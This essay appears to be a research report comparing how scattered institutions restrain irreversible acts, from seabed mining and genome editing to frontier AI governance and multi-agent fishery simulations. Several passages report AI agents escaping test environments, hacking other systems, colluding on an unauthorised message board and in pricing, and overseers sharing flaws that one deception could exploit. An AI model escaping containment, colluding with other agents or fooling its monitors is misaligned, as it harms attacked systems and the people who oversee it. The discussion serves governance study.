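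The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up permits, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American branch. Its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, so in effect the company had turned to a second regulator when the first was slow to approve what it wanted. James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, objects that the American process lets companies bypass the protections agreed at the United Nations.

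Other firms have followed. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of the American process in June 2026 (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA has since certified The Metals Company's exploration application, its first certification of this kind since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency had not let the public see studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

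The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In November the US government also awarded its first leases to explore for minerals in its own deep waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. The winning company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), or about 19 cents an acre.

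Commercial mining had not begun in international waters by early December 2026. Even with an American permit, The Metals Company would need help from other countries. Its mining ship belongs to a Swiss contractor, and it has used a Japanese smelter for trial processing. Switzerland and Japan are both members of the convention and could refuse to help. Some customers might also refuse to buy the minerals, since BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI pledged in 2021 not to buy deep-sea minerals for the time being. But a company with enough money and American support could probably replace a ship or a smelter within a few years.

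### Features that go with restraint

| | Genome editing | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering | Deep-sea mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Many fertility clinics with specialist help | Nobody yet | About ten states | A few companies with a state's backing |
| Cost | Perhaps a few million dollars | Unknown | About $18 billion a year per degree | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
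| Private gain | Small for preventing disease, possibly large for enhancement | Small | Small unless governments pay | Large if metal prices are high |
| Visibility | Low | Low | High | High |
| Agreement about harm | Wide agreement that it is unsafe now | Near-agreement | Sharp disagreement | Disagreement |
| Position in early December 2026 | Three known births, companies preparing | Not created | Tiny releases, no large programme | American licensing under way, no commercial mining |

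Restraint is most clearly associated with agreement about harm. Researchers who had reason to build mirror life voluntarily gave it up, and He Jiankui's experiment led China to tighten its law. The American government does not accept that the harm of seabed mining outweighs the benefit, and it has issued its own licences despite a treaty and a standing organisation.

Restraint also tends to occur where private gain is low, and the low gain may partly explain why scientists agree that mirror organisms are dangerous. A company that has spent years preparing to mine the seabed has a reason to doubt warnings about the harm. Nobody has yet built a business on mirror organisms, and if someone had, scientists might find it harder to agree.

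Restraint can be difficult even when few actors are capable of acting alone. Only ten states could cool the planet by a degree on their own, and the two that could ignore everyone else's objections are the hardest to restrain. High cost is also only a partial safeguard, because it excludes rogue individuals but not governments.

Visibility has not been enough to restrain actors either. The American applications to mine the seabed are public, but the Seabed Authority cannot punish the United States. China could punish He Jiankui, who was within its borders, even though his experiment remained hidden from the authorities until the twins had been born. When an actor was able and ready to go ahead, the outcome depended largely on whether someone else controlled something it needed, such as a grant, a launch site or a medical licence.

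Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, particularly when the features tend to occur together. For example, there is strong agreement against creating mirror life and little private gain in doing so, but it is also the only one of the four acts that nobody can yet perform.

### How much silence proves

The main objection to these cases is that restraint may have lasted only because the acts were difficult or unprofitable, in which case the institutions contributed little to it.

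The strength of the evidence depends on how many attempts people would otherwise have made. If a is the expected number of attempts over some period, and institutions stop a share s of them, the chance that nobody succeeds is

e^(−a(1 − s))

Suppose the institutions are equally likely to be useless or to stop nine attempts in ten. If people would make an average of two attempts in a decade, the chance of a decade without a successful attempt is 14% with useless institutions and 82% with effective ones. Such a decade should raise confidence that the institutions work from 50% to 86%. If the act is so hard that people would make an average of only 0.05 attempts in a decade, the chances are 95% and 99.5%, and a decade without a successful attempt should raise confidence to just 51%.

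Mirror life belongs with the second calculation. Nobody could have made mirror bacteria in the two years since the 2024 warning, so their absence is almost no evidence that the warning worked.

The history of seabed mining also supports the objection. Mining companies tested equipment in the 1970s, before the Authority existed, and gave up largely because metal prices fell. Decades of apparent restraint followed, and the Authority's rules faced their hardest test only when governments and companies wanted more metal for batteries and weapons, which renewed the pressure to mine.

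Genome editing offers mixed evidence of restraint. Producing gene-edited babies has been possible since at least 2018, so the lack of further known births is stronger evidence than the absence of mirror bacteria. But few couples have a medical reason to edit their embryos, since most can have them screened for disease instead. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit. Editing for intelligence might attract many more customers, but experts doubt that it would work. Another birth might also have stayed secret, as the twins' birth did until He Jiankui announced it.

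Better evidence of restraint comes from people who were able and willing to act but stopped. Harvard's researchers had planned a balloon test, the Alameda team had already begun spraying, and Rebrikov wanted to implant edited embryos. Public records show that the first two projects were cancelled after objections or votes. It is less certain that objections stopped Rebrikov, who may also have faced technical problems or a shortage of willing patients.

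However, these were mostly researchers who worked in public and cared about approval. He Jiankui concealed his work, and Make Sunsets went ahead without asking. The cases show that scattered institutions can stop people who depend on them, but give much less reason to expect these institutions to stop a determined actor with its own money, equipment and legal protection.

Governance may also be part of the reason some acts remain difficult. The American rider blocks the clinical trials through which companies would learn to edit embryos reliably, and funders who refuse to support mirror life research leave its technical problems unsolved. This protection lasts only until someone else funds the work, as investors have already begun to do for genome editing.

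## Advanced AI systems as actors and as overseers

No single body makes rules for all developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. In July 2026 a United Nations forum on AI met for the first time, and 29 countries agreed to found a new AI organisation. Governments and companies issued three joint declarations between September and November. These bodies are formally independent and often refer to each other's work, so they roughly fit the 1961 definition of polycentric governance. But they have no common way to settle disputes, and most cannot make a developer do anything.

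### What each body can compel

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | What it can do if a developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, including China and Russia | Nothing so far |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | More than 30 countries | Nothing |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The US president and six American companies | Nothing |
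| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Nothing |
| European Commission | Acts for the 27 EU states | Evaluate its models, restrict their sale and fine it |
| Independent evaluators | Research groups and public institutes | Publish criticism, or use whatever access a law or contract gives them |

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July and will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue's legitimacy comes from including every country on formally equal terms, but this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all of them will accept. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation.

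China led the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan among the founders, and *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) adds Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI. The organization is supposed to help members build AI skills, match suppliers with buyers and align technical standards, but its listed functions do not include inspecting or penalising developers.

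WAICO's members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 29 signatories join, 20 will make a quorum, and if only those 20 vote, 14 votes will be enough to pass a decision. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries could form a quorum. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually issue binding principles. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, is not among the founders.

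In September, Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries had signed within days, but not the United States or China. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the call and the WAICO treaty, so the two groups of signatories are not simply rival blocs.

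The White House accord of 29 September, which includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can break a promise worded this way. The firmest commitment is that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

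Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration in November, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. The declaration commits developers to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and promises confidential channels for whistleblowers (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It sets no penalties, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

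The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it expected a 50% chance of paying that much, the fine would deter it only from acts expected to bring in less than €750 million. Losing European customers could cost it more, but this threat is weaker when a company uses a model only in its own laboratories.

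The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

Independent evaluators usually depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic has voluntarily let some evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but it could withdraw that access. In November METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may have been a good reason, but outsiders cannot check. The factory auditors in Gujarat reported pollution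 more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them, and AI evaluators might also need independent funding and a legal right of access.

### A network of evaluators

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) supports the testing and incident reporting proposed in the Finnish and Norwegian call but is wary of its proposal for a new global institution. Governments currently rely on AI companies for much of the evidence needed to regulate those companies. Komaitis would remedy this by building expertise in many countries and connecting it, as engineers did with the internet.

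The internet has no single governing body. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks and devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the network, and the response was disorganised. Countries, companies and universities then set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created FIRST, a forum where the teams could share information and coordinate.

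Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to use comparable methods, so that researchers in Nairobi can check a result from London. Accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle the most capable models, and companies would give those institutes controlled access. Local institutes might notice problems that a distant one would miss, such as a model's poor performance in a regional language.

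*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends this approach beyond evaluation by applying Ostrom's design principles to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. A benchmark, for example, is a shared resource because people must maintain it, even though using it does not deplete it. A group that maintains one would need rules about who contributes and who may change it. Such a group could make evaluators less dependent on companies, but its rules would bind only its members.

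AI development is far more concentrated than the internet, which weakens the comparison between them, as Komaitis partly concedes. A few companies control most of the computing power and the best models, and can refuse to let an institute test them. Internet standards are also partly self-enforcing, because a network that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others. A developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model, and may save money. Finally, emergency teams usually respond after an attack has begun. This worked for the Morris worm because people could clean and reconnect the computers, but it would not work after an irreversible act.

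Concentration also has an advantage. If only a few companies can build the most capable models, governments have fewer actors to restrain, at least until others catch up.

### Limits on all the leading companies

Many people in the industry want limits that would cover every leading developer. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

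*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

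Such a wait would come before a company uses the new model for research, while it could still decide not to. It would give evaluators a fixed period to find problems, which is more than most current arrangements guarantee.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

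The threshold experiments help explain why a numerical limit is attractive. Groups cooperated much better when they knew exactly where the threshold lay, and a perplexity limit would tell every company exactly how far it could go. But the companies would have chosen that limit themselves, and the level of ability at which people might lose control of a model would remain unknown and could lie on either side of it.

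Critics also distrust the people making the proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules in their own favour. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the plan but objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes its rivals to go faster too.

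Leading companies could well benefit from rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. This is a reason to let others write and enforce the rules, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary. A more serious problem is that American legislation would not bind Chinese developers, and an agreement among the leading companies would not bind anyone who caught up later. Amodei proposes limiting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with it on safety. The White House has taken a small step by arranging a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

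The two approaches are partly compatible. A government that wants to block risky training needs evaluators who can recognise it, and those evaluators need someone with the power to act on their findings. Amodei's plan would also give several authorities a role. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants American states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and courts to hold companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the legislation.

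### Language models that share a fishery

So far AI has been something people govern, but AI agents could also use a shared resource or monitor its other users. Piatti and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can sustain a commons.

In one version, five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone caught and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can repeat this every month. If each tries to take 12, the stock recovers only to 80 tonnes and then 40, and in the third month they catch all that remains. Each agent ends up with 32 tonnes, compared with 120 over a year of taking 10 a month.

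Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this game and similar ones about pasture and pollution. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in just over half of its runs, and most of the others almost never did. When the agents could not talk, they overused the resource by roughly a fifth more. They did better when the prompt included a reminder of what would happen if everyone took as much as they were considering. This suggests that many failed because they had not worked out the long-term effects of their actions.

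Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could cooperate without the reminder, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like the strong models.

Greater reasoning ability does not always help models cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave models a public goods game in which each agent could join a group that allowed members to punish each other or one that did not. In the human experiment the game was based on, most people eventually chose the group with punishment and contributed heavily. Some ordinary language models also cooperated well, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, often did not. Better reasoning may make it easier for a model to work out the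 sustainable catch, but it may also lead the model to find sooner that free-riding is profitable.

Sanctions reduced collusion between AI agents more than instructions did in an experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported in 2026. The agents ran competing firms, which could collude to raise their profits at customers' expense. Without any governance, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written prohibition in the prompt made no reliable difference, but a system that detected signs of collusion and imposed published penalties cut the figure to about 6%.

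These results come from simple games, and the models tested in GovSim are now two years old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The agents also could not disable the monitor, leave the game or gain lasting power over the others, whereas a post-AGI actor might.

Selection could also change how AI agents behave over time, because companies copy the systems that perform well and drop the rest. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory that separates competition within groups from competition between them.

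Suppose two firms each run ten agents on separate fisheries. Eight of the first firm's agents fish with restraint, but only two of the second firm's do. The first firm prospers and expands to two copies of each restrained agent and three of each greedy one, since the greedy ones catch more. The second firm's fishery declines, and the firm keeps all eight greedy agents but only one of the restrained ones.

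| | Restrained agents before | Restrained agents after |
|---|---|---|
| First firm | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| Second firm | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Both firms | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

Restraint becomes less common within each firm but more common overall, because the more restrained firm grows. If both firms fished in the same lake, the more restrained firm would lose this advantage. A global commons is like that shared lake, so competition between firms might do little to favour restraint. Harré expects rules such as Ostrom's to change which behaviour spreads, but the framework is theoretical, and nobody has measured such selection among post-AGI actors.

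### Cheaper agreements and faster action

AI could make it cheaper for users to organise. In the earlier pasture example, nineteen herders would each gain about $153 a season from a limit on grazing. If negotiation and monitoring cost each of them $200, they would leave the pasture open. If AI agents could do the same work for $50, each herder would have a net gain of about $103. Groups that are now too large to reach an agreement might then be able to reach one.

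How advanced AI would affect polycentric governance is still mostly conjecture. Automated monitoring already exists, but governments don't respond to most of the methane alerts it produces. Easier bargaining would also help AI agents conspire. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

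AI agents can also act much faster than institutions respond. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The first two sessions of the UN Global Dialogue will be ten months apart. These delays matter little for slow problems, but post-AGI actors might complete every precursor step before any committee could meet, though how quickly they could do so is unknown.

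Overseers could let an automatic system cut off an agent's computing power as soon as it detected a suspicious act, and people could then decide whether to restore it. If most alerts were false, this would interrupt a lot of harmless work, but the effects of a few hours' interruption can usually be reversed. The effects of stopping a hospital system or a defence against an attack might be irreversible, so such systems would need different rules.

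### Many copies with the same flaw

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them may make the same mistake. Three overseers that use the same model may therefore offer little more protection than one. An actor that finds a way to deceive one copy can try it on all the others.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled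 them.

Both studies used ordinary tests, so they do not show how often AI overseers would miss the same attempt at an irreversible act. This could happen less often if the overseers had different information, or more often if an opponent searched for weaknesses they share.

Shared flaws have a different effect on actors. Suppose fifty actors each use an AI adviser with a 1% chance of wrongly recommending a catastrophic act. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one adviser recommends it is about 39%. If all fifty advisers are copies that always err together, the chance is 1%. Identical advisers could therefore make it less likely that any actor commits such an act by mistake, although nobody would dissent if the mistake occurred. Real copies would see different information and face the choice many times, so they would not always agree.

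Actors and overseers that use the same model pose a further danger, because the flaw that causes the actor's mistake could also stop the overseer from noticing it. Overseers could reduce this risk by combining AI with people and simple instruments. For example, an argument that fools every copy of an AI overseer will not change the reading on a data centre's electricity meter, although the meter does not show what a model is doing.

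## Dividing powers between a centre and many authorities

A single global overseer might be able to stop any actor anywhere, but there would be no backup if it failed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous future technology turns out to be and whether people could still correct the overseer's mistakes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing their own people and restraining each other. "Devastation" means the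 death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A first strike that destroys all the enemy's weapons | Enforcement against states |
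| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Enforcement against states that refuse to cut emissions |
| Everyone misjudges a technology | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Better knowledge |

The case for a central authority depends on the urn containing a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom leaves this question open but thinks nobody should be confident that the urn contains none. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. History cannot settle the question, since it was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

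Milder remedies would also have to fail. Background checks and limits on laboratory equipment would help with some technologies, at least for a time. Changing people's motives would help much less. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because with the worst technologies a single person would be enough. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would not be deterred by any penalty.

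Governments would then have to stop people before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments would need to build the system before the discovery, since a dangerous method could spread online within hours. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

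Domestic policing does not restrain governments. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But even without a world government, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine have them. Scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war with each other, while other experts think the danger was always very low.

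Even if all these claims are true, they make a much stronger case for particular powers than for a general government. Bostrom acknowledges that the argument covers only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve conflicts that could otherwise devastate civilisation. National police forces could do most of the monitoring, but a system of many independent authorities lacks a reliable way to stop a government that will not police its people or is itself preparing such an act.

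A central authority might not help when everyone misjudges a technology. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. A world authority that trusted the same calculation would also have gone ahead, but independent reviewers might have found the error.

### A centre that nobody outside could correct

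A central authority could make an honest mistake, fall under the control of a faction, or commit to a harmful ideology. Bostrom's earlier essay on singletons describes how other countries limit such failures today. A badly governed country may fall behind its rivals or lose its people to them. Other states may intervene, and more successful societies give its citizens a model for reform. A world authority would have no neighbours to check it in these ways. If the wrong group captured it, Bostrom writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

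An authority that kept people safe but punished dissent would defeat the purpose of a long reflection, because it would take away people's means of working out what is valuable.

The objection is strongest if a bad regime could last. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign power won a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI surveillance could help a regime identify dissenters, and that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time without competition from other states. This is hard to test. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, which defends the idea that societies might stay stable for billions of years, calls the blog's main earlier discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". But a regime could do permanent harm in a few centuries, which would be long enough to divide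 up the stars.

Bostrom notes that a good singleton could maintain many different societies within itself. This would preserve some of the benefits of competition, but only while the singleton allowed it.

Permanent mistakes can also happen without a central authority. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that even if owners later traded star systems, the first allocation would strongly influence the final one. Rival states racing into space might produce that first allocation within decades. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which colonists in such a race use up much of what they are competing for.

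A central authority with limited powers could be safer than either a powerful one or none at all. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next century is 20% without a central authority. A powerful authority would lower it to 2% but would have a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The combined risk would be about 12%, so having the authority would be safer than having none, unless its chance of becoming a tyranny were above about 18%. An authority with narrower powers might lower the chance of catastrophe only to 6% but have just a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny, for a combined risk of about 9%. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who consider extinction much worse than tyranny would weigh the two risks differently.

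### One AI project or several

A central authority might also arise without anyone deciding to create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It would require very fast, sustained AI progress, and one project would have to keep the gains to itself.

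*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, compares this prospect with a world of many AI systems and owners. In such a world, many actors could gain the means to launch catastrophic attacks, and each would have to fear a takeover by another. But a single project would attract ruthless people who wanted to control it, and one accident or theft could compromise everything. Rivals who thought a takeover was near might also attack first. The essay adds that centralised rule has historically accompanied totalitarianism. That is weak evidence about a world government, because every past dictatorship had foreign rivals, and those rivals may have restrained it or made it more brutal.

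In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) warns that a single superintelligent governing agent would be a catastrophic single point of failure. It holds that polycentric structures give the strongest protection against failures that happen together. They can give this protection only if the authorities do not all depend on the same AI models.

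*The value of moral diversity* gives another reason to divide power among many people. Members of a small group that seizes power together are likely to share a background, such as employment at the same AI laboratory. A larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to pursue the right values, and that person could do a great deal of good if the others wanted nothing incompatible. If one in ten powerful people has this aim, a group of ten chosen independently has a 65% chance of including at least one. The same arithmetic applies to people who want something terrible, so diversity helps only if no member can do irreversible harm alone.

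*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues for combining distributed and central power. It values competition between AI developers but holds that distributed systems handle sudden, system-wide shocks poorly, and it suggests central safeguards such as oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise considers neither concentrated nor widely spread power automatically safe. It argues that safety depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in power accountable.

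### What states do for local commons

Successful local commons already combine self-government with a higher authority. Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, identifies four things a state can do for the users of a shared resource:

- It can threaten to impose a solution if they fail to agree.
- It can supply fairly neutral information, since people tend to favour the facts that suit them.
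- It can provide a place to negotiate, where agreements are cheap to reach and binding.
- It can help monitor compliance and punish violations.

The court in the Raymond Basin case did all of these. Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014) quotes Ostrom's description of a neighbouring area, where users took their first steps "in the shadow of a court order" but imposed the limits on themselves. Viallon and Nahrath cite a similar list by Ostrom of what larger systems can do for local groups, which includes information, arenas and support for monitoring, but not the threat.

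Without pressure from above, such agreements have been rare in California. *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* found that 309 of the state's 445 groundwater basins allowed unlimited pumping and another 105 had weak plans, which leaves 31. A 2014 state law required local agencies in the more heavily used basins to make their pumping sustainable, and let the state step in if they failed. Water districts, cities and counties formed hundreds of agencies, and *The Political Economy of Groundwater Management* has data on 343 of them. This is good evidence that a mandate gets people to negotiate, but it doesn't show how much water the agencies have saved.

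Mansbridge points out that there is no state at the international level, and calls for overarching institutions that would do a state's work without losing local knowledge and commitment. Some of this work is already under way through the United Nations' methane alerts, which supply information, and the Montreal Protocol, which provides a place to negotiate and a sanction. But no international body can credibly threaten to impose a solution on a very powerful state.

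### Where many centres fit the problem

*Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis 2016) gives several reasons why climate policy suits a polycentric order. These reasons apply less well to irreversible acts by post-AGI actors.

| Reason climate policy suits many centres | Does it apply to irreversible acts? |
|---|---|
| Bodies at many levels obviously need to act | Partly, but one failure anywhere may be decisive |
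| No single authority could plausibly take control | Perhaps not, if one actor gains a large technological lead |
| Actors have no powerful authority to appeal to, so they must work together | Not for an actor that expects to need nobody afterwards |
| Links between policy areas open up closed circles of insiders | Less so if secrecy keeps outsiders away |

McGinnis quotes an argument he wrote with Daniel Cole that total domination is very difficult because a would-be ruler must control politics, the economy, religion and even family life. AI could make domination easier by replacing the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation past rulers needed.

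McGinnis also describes "polycentric failures". A system that grows piece by piece leaves gaps, and bodies with vetoes can block improvements. A group stuck at one level can often appeal to a higher or lower one, though this does not help against the most powerful states. Slow progress is another problem. The American campaign against smoking, one of McGinnis's examples of success, began with an official report in 1964 and took decades.

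Vincent Ostrom thought independent centres needed shared law, and McGinnis quotes his requirement that a highly federal system be subject to "an enforceable system of constitutional law". McGinnis also sees a role for leadership from higher authorities, even with some coercion. Supporters of a centre and supporters of many authorities therefore disagree largely about which powers the centre should have.

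### One launch under three designs

Suppose a firm, with its government's support, wants to send self-copying probes to a thousand stars. In January it starts building a giant laser in space to propel them. In June it will fit the probes with the machinery that lets them copy themselves, and in October it will launch them, after which nobody can catch them.

Under one design, a central body can block a short list of acts and do nothing else. Bostrom mentions a similar possibility, a singleton that merely enforces a few background conditions. Satellites detect the laser in January, but lasers have harmless uses, so the body only sends inspectors. In June the inspectors find the copying machinery. A separate panel of judges confirms that the launch is on the list and orders the firm to remove the machinery. The firm refuses, and the body disables the laser in August.

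The firm could get round the list by launching ordinary probes and later sending them instructions for building copies. Its government could also keep the inspectors out. To close such gaps, the body would also ask for authority over preparations, which might include every large laser and then much of robotics. Each extension could seem reasonable. The body would also need enough force to overcome the strongest state, and could then ignore its own list.

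Under a second design, five regional bodies must all consent, and every large laser has a lock that opens only with codes from all five. The firm applies in June and describes its mission as exploration. Four regions trust its documents and approve. The fifth sends its own inspectors, who find the copying machinery, so it withholds its code.

The firm might respond by removing the lock. The regions must then decide whether to use force, and requiring unanimity would now protect the firm, because its own region could veto any action. Suppose each region independently judges a launch correctly 90% of the time.

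| Regions that must agree to stop a launch | Dangerous launches stopped | Harmless launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 41% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

One solution is to let any region order a short pause, which ends unless three regions confirm it. This would delay many harmless launches, but few beyond the short pause. The figures are too optimistic if regions protect their own firms or rely on the same faulty evidence.

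Regional bodies could also use their codes to bargain over unrelated issues. A region might refuse every launch, even an urgent mission to deflect an asteroid, until the others accepted its terms on trade. If one alliance gained control of three regions, only three independent decision makers would remain.

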